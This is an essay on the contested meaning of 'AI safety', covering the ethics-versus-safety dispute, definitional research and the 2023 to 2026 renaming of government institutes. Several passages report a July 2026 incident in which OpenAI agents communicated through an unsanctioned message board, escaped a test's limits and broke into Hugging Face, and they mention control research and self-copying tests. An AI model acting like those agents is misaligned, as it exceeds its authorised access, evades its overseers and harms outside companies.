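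Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the claim about public attention but provides little evidence about funding or careers. The effect on funding depends on the funder. A donor who cares only about extinction probably wouldn't have paid for a fairness audit instead, but a government with one budget for AI might well have to choose between the two.

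Some people on the safety side also reply that ethics researchers make recommendations nobody can implement. An engineer told to make a model more "inclusive" may not know what to change in its training. This objection has some force against vague principles but little against the 2018 face study, which reported error rates that a company could reduce.

### The American dispute of 2024

In March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, held a panel on what AI safety should include. Google's Gemini had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and by then people were treating the diversity of generated images as part of AI safety. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans were different problems and needed different names. He said most people working on bias had been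 scornful of extinction risk. He also said, without giving evidence, that they were probably broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to kill that work.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested the milder step of naming the specific concern, so that someone worried about deepfakes would say "deepfakes". One person at the panel feared that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI", and that work on bioweapons would suffer as a result. Albergotti also wanted separate terms. As a comparison, he asked readers to imagine the US agency that protects workers from physical harm also taking on discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

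Nelson replied that academics and company trust and safety teams had been the first to work on safe algorithms, that they had always defined safety broadly, and that the British AI Safety Institute was the one trying to narrow the definition. According to Albergotti, a small group worried about catastrophe had used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the previous decade, and people working on bias had seen themselves as working in another field. Nelson is right that the work was broad, but Hibbard in 2003 and Yampolskiy in 2011 were writing about very powerful machines, so the record supports Albergotti on the use of the phrase itself.

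The term's vagueness can also be useful. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different groups can cooperate over without agreeing on a precise definition. The White House Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about AI that might cause mass casualties or huge financial damage, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

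### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller studied how separate the two research communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords (114 for safety, 102 for ethics) and that a language model then judged relevant. They called a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one list. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out those with only one paper in the collection.

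Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. Safety and ethics authors were also somewhat less connected through chains of co-authors than they would be by chance. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. And 51% of the 4,564 authors they mapped had a mixed record, which suggests that the two sides are not completely separate. The study also can't detect people who read each other's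 work without writing together, and it leaves out preprints and company reports.

### What should the definition include?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use published research to argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 results. They sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that makes a classifier fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discuss extinction.

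They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety. They warn that identifying it with existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. It may also lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

The search partly determined the result. A search for "robust" finds a lot of work on noisy data, which the researchers may never have called AI safety. The review leaves out most preprints and the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, and the search ended on 1 November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review still shows that researchers do a large amount of work on making AI safe for reasons other than preventing extinction.

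Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but often don't act on it. Their evidence is a set of quotations, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of ML safety and Wikipedia's article, which defines the field by harm in general before adding that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The quotations show that prominent people talk this way, but not how common it is. Their reading of one quotation is also debatable. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote about "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and Harding and Kirk-Giannini take this as a name for the whole field, but he may have meant only the safety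 of AGI.

They argue that a good definition should explain why typical safety projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. They point out that research on robustness or interpretability applies to present systems as much as to future ones. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for bombs because of the text it learned from, so a definition restricted to catastrophe would separate problems that have the same cause. A definition restricted to engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

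Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to show that their definition would reduce more harm. The first ranks every project by how much harm it should prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The first should prevent the most harm, because it never has to pass over a better project for being of the wrong kind. They answer the worry that work on extinction would then lose its priority by saying that it would keep it if it deserved to, though they suspect it does not.

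Their ideal community does well because it ranks projects correctly, but a definition can't make anyone do that. Real funders don't know how much harm a project will prevent, and may favour whatever is popular or easy to measure. The commenter who predicted in 2017 that university departments would relabel ordinary robotics to get safety money was worried about this. A separate name might protect research on extinction from these pressures, even if the broad definition is more logical. Yudkowsky's point about fair loans also holds. Hate speech and bomb recipes may well have a common remedy, but it is much less clear that an auditor of loan decisions and someone studying whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown need to attend the same conference.

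The definition is also narrower than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it leaves out much work on power and legitimacy, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on transparency valued for its own sake. It therefore excludes much of AI ethics, which is in tension with their recommendation that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of "safety" has widened, but do not say whether this is progress. They use the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual widening of a harm-related concept. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. The term later spread sideways to adults at work and people online, and downwards to acts that are unintentional or happen only once. In Fearnley and Habli's account, "safety" has spread sideways from injury, property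 damage and environmental harm to systemic injustice and extinction, and downwards from trauma to anxiety, low mood and addictive use.

They think much of this came from the technology, since a chatbot that holds long personal conversations can affect people in ways that older machines could not. Some of the evidence for the newer harms is weak. They cite a finding that mental state deteriorated in over 34.4% of participants who talked regularly with character-based chatbots, but those participants were simulated users.

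A wider concept of safety encourages risk assessors to look at more of what could go wrong and at how different harms interact. It also requires anyone writing a safety case to state which harms it covers. But the word may stop meaning much. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli add that a blurred concept makes "safetywashing" easier, as when a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrow definition makes it easier too, because a company can talk about future catastrophes while resisting regulation now. Both kinds of abuse seem possible, so the risk of abuse isn't a reason to prefer either definition.

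Concern about extinction "crept" into safety if the starting point is safety engineering. But people discussing "AI safety" under that name were already talking about extinction early on, and concern about a user's mood came later.

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) argue for widening safety assessments of AI to cover psychological harm, partly because of what happened with social media, but not systemic harm, which they think current safety methods can't handle. A chatbot that drives a user to despair would then be a safety problem, while a hiring program that disadvantages a whole group would mostly be a problem for other fields. Their argument is about what safety engineers can assess, so someone could accept it and still think that systemic harm matters more.

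### "Responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and teacher, would rather drop the term. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Ng (2025) argues that a general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe. Nobody worries about "laptop safety", because whether a laptop does harm depends on what someone does with it. He contrasts the laptop with an aeroplane, which is unsafe if it is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He thinks AI is like the laptop, so people should talk about "responsible AI" and try to stop harmful applications. His argument works well for deepfake pornography, one of his examples, because the harm comes from a person's decision to make the images.

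It works less well for a model that acts against its instructions. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent turned out to have hacked into another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them in a controlled way. An agent that breaks into a company when its operators wanted something else is more like the aeroplane than the laptop.

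Ng could answer that OpenAI chose to run the tests and give the agent the access it needed, and that "responsible AI" rightly keeps the blame on the company. That seems correct about blame, but OpenAI's engineers would still have to work out why the model did it and how to contain the next one. To do that, they need to treat the model itself as something that can be unsafe.

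## 2023 to 2026: governments adopt "safety" and turn to "security"

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Within about a year Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada each had an AI Safety Institute, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes linked them. By the end of 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the network had all removed "safety" from their names.

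### The two institutes of 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. The declaration focused mainly on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It warned that these models could do catastrophic harm if people misused them or could not control them. It also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, which helps to explain Tasioulas's complaint that it stretched the word "safety" to cover almost everything.

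The British AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched that week, was limited to advanced AI. Its remit would not have included a simple program that a local council used to look for benefit fraud, however unfair the program was. The institute's founding paper was less restrictive about harms, covering effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control.

Kamala Harris announced the American institute the same week, in the London speech where she asked whose harms count as existential. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Her examples included a man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a father wrongly jailed because of biased face recognition. Neither example requires an advanced system, so her definition covered a wider range of both technology and harm than the British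 one.

The two institutes did much the same work, though. In late 2024 they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release, looking at what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development. They did not publish a test of anything like the insurance algorithm. The American institute was a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which dealt with bias in separate guidance on managing AI risk. Harris was describing the Biden administration's policy more than the institute's work.

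### Vance in Paris

The summit organisers moved away from the word "safety" before any institute did. The 2024 meeting was called the AI Seoul Summit, and safety was one theme alongside innovation and inclusivity. The next, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. On 11 February, JD Vance, the American vice president, told the Paris audience "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he was there to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

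Besides making his economic argument, Vance said he suspected that large companies ask for safety rules because the rules keep out smaller competitors. He also thought governments were using online safety as a pretext for censorship, and contrasted stopping a predator from reaching a child with stopping an adult from reading what the government calls misinformation. He wanted to give safety less attention, not to abandon all concern about it. Ng argued for "responsible AI" partly in reply to this speech.

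The charge of censorship fits some things called safety much better than others. Companies do decide, in the name of safety, what a chatbot may say, and Google's AI-generated pictures of Black founding fathers had made that subject partisan in 2024. But the charge has little to do with whether a model can help someone culture a virus, the kind of question the two government institutes spent their time on. Because "AI safety" covered both, the charge could also damage the institutes' work, as one person at the 2024 panel had feared.

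### Britain says "security"

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris summit's closing statement. Britain said this was partly because the statement did not deal properly with national security. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

His department said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

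Freedom of speech had never been a significant part of the institute's work, so there was little to remove, and the mention makes more sense as reassurance to people who took "safety" to mean "censorship". The government did not give Vance's speech as a reason, and it had probably planned the change before he spoke, but the Trump administration's views were already well known.

### America says "standards" and "innovation"

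*Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he kept the part of the institute's work that dealt with national security.

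The new center was to develop voluntary standards, be industry's main contact for testing, and evaluate risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It was also to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and to resist foreign regulation of American companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than American models and more often repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The government was therefore still concerned with models' political content, though no longer under the name "safety".

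| Body | Stated remit | Examples of its work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 to February 2025 | Advanced AI: misuse, effects on society, loss of control | Tests of hacking, biology and chemistry skills, and of resistance to jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute, from February 2025 | Serious risks with security implications, but not bias or free speech | Similar tests, and research on self-copying, persuasion, alignment and control |
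| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to June 2025 | In Harris's speech, all AI risks | Tests of hacking, biology and software skills; guidance on misuse |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Voluntary standards, support for industry, national security | Similar tests, and evaluations of Chinese models |

The network of institutes followed in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work without stating its purpose. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. But Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, after both original institutes had changed their names, and the expert report that governments commissioned at Bletchley is still called the *International AI Safety Report*.

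### Harm with and without an adversary

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment on the British announcement by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, explains the usual distinction between the two words. People use "safety" when something might be faulty, as in aviation, and "security" when they fear an attack, as with airport baggage scanners.

The difference between safety and security affects how engineers work. An engineer can estimate how often dangerous gusts will hit a bridge and decide whether the risk is acceptable, but a saboteur will look for the bridge's weakest bolt. Similarly, if a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in ten million, that may be tolerable among ordinary users, but an attacker who finds the prompt can use it every time. Security engineers therefore consider the worst an attacker could do, and give much less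 weight to a low average failure rate.

The distinction between safety and security breaks down when the model itself behaves like an attacker. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah to the AI minister, describes the hacking incident of July 2026. Several OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face had suffered a security breach, but for OpenAI the incident was closer to an accident, since its own product had done something that nobody there wanted. Yet the agents had worked around the obstacles in front of them, so an estimate based on random faults would have been of little use. Researchers on "AI control" deal with this problem by applying security methods to what a safety engineer would call a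 malfunction, designing safeguards on the assumption that the model may be trying to defeat them.

Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both "safety" and "security", and the Center for AI Policy notes that people also use it when discussing AI. A translator has to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security", so the English word in a translated speech is poor evidence of which one a Chinese official meant. Chinese engineers can still distinguish the two by adding another word, as in the standard terms for "functional safety" and "network security".

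French only partly separates "safety" from "security". In November 2026, the French president's office published a declaration titled *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026). The French title uses one noun, "sécurité", where the English version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), uses two. But the first sentence of the French text has separate adjectives, "sûre" for "safe" and "sécurisée" for "secure". A government that works in English has to choose a noun for its institute's name, and in 2025 that choice became a political signal.

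### For and against the change

Supporters of the change can argue that "security" is clearer. The Center for AI Policy observed that for some people "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in America. An institute with around a hundred technical staff can't study every harm, and ministers who ignore a warning about "safety" may listen to one about biological weapons. According to Krueger, people worried about extinction had used a similar tactic when they adopted the term "AI safety" itself because it sounded more respectable.

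The Center for AI Policy was nevertheless worried about the new scope. The harms on the British list all involve someone misusing AI, so the list leaves out technical failures, such as a model failing while it runs a power grid. The Center compared focusing only on misuse to checking who the pilot is while ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. It didn't much mind what the institutes were called, as long as they studied technical failures as well as misuse.

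Kyle's promise that the British institute's work would not change was broadly true. Two months after the renaming, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, and in July 2025 it announced a fund for alignment research. Its researchers also surveyed people who use AI for emotional support, a subject that has little to do with national security. The AI Security Institute now describes its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial" and lists safeguards, alignment and control among the solutions it works on. The important change was the exclusion of bias, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected to it at the time. Automated decisions can still treat people unfairly, and one fewer public body now looks into the problem.

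A different objection comes from engineers who certify dangerous systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vague new ones. Heidy Khlaaf had worked on the safety of nuclear and other critical systems. She and Sarah Myers West point out that defence and nuclear engineers have long had to show that a system meets a fixed limit on risk, and that society had some say in setting it. Nobody has agreed such limits for general-purpose models. Without them, Khlaaf and West argue, companies invoke an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to hurry models into military use with weaker checks than any other weapon component would get.

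The criticism applies to the old name as much as the new one, since the critics think the revision began when people took the word "safety" away from engineers. The argument is strong for military systems, because a commander needs evidence that a model can reliably tell a barracks from a school, and testing whether it can describe how to make a toxin doesn't provide that. It is weaker as an argument against studying catastrophic risks at all, because the established methods don't suit a system that might escape its operators' control.

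### Official language in 2026

The American government then changed the "AI" half of the phrase too. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order applies to the executive branch's letters, websites and policy documents, and that it gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. In federal usage, Super Intelligence therefore includes a program that recommends films. Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a mind far beyond any human one, so anyone warning American officials about such a mind will now have to explain which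 meaning they intend.

Federal agencies have complied unevenly. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the day after the order but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

The testing center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that political appointees could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while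 others hope that being close to the president will bring it more money. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director.

The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This matters more than the name, because outsiders can no longer compare the center's work with its stated remit, as they could in 2024 when the institute published results. Neither "safety" nor "security" appears in the center's name, though the Associated Press still described it as the US center for AI safety.

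British ministers were using both "safety" and "security" by the autumn of 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister on 12 October, called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". His examples included a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a social media ban for under-16s. This is the sense of "safety" that trust and safety teams use. A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was mostly about cyber defence. It included a plan to consider "loss of control", in which AI systems evade human oversight, within the law on cyber security. That is reasonable for a hospital, which needs to keep out a runaway agent in much the same way as a human intruder, but it does not make the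 agent less likely to evade oversight.

The AI Security Institute's own directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they wrote that "current safety techniques" had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

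The danger they described does not require a terrorist or fraudster, and it is close to what Yampolskiy and Fox feared from machines that redesign themselves. The directors of an institute with "Security" in its name used the word "safety" for the techniques against it. Burnham also used "safety" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He credited Sunak with founding "the AI Security Institute", although it received that name only after Sunak had left office.

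Elsewhere the two words are used together. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter called "Safety and Security". Companies had already paired the words in 2023, when they made voluntary promises of "safe, secure" development to the Biden administration. On 9 November 2026 nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want a common way to evaluate frontier models that covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as misalignment and loss of control. The companies also promised to have a means of shutting down their models, including during training. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris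 Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

Britain and the signatories in Paris are again using "safety" in official language, chiefly for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The American government has signed neither the Paris statement of 2025 nor the Paris Call. The Paris Call does not mention bias or discrimination. Harris wanted "AI safety" to include the insurance algorithm and the wrongful arrest, but both are still outside the British institute's remit.
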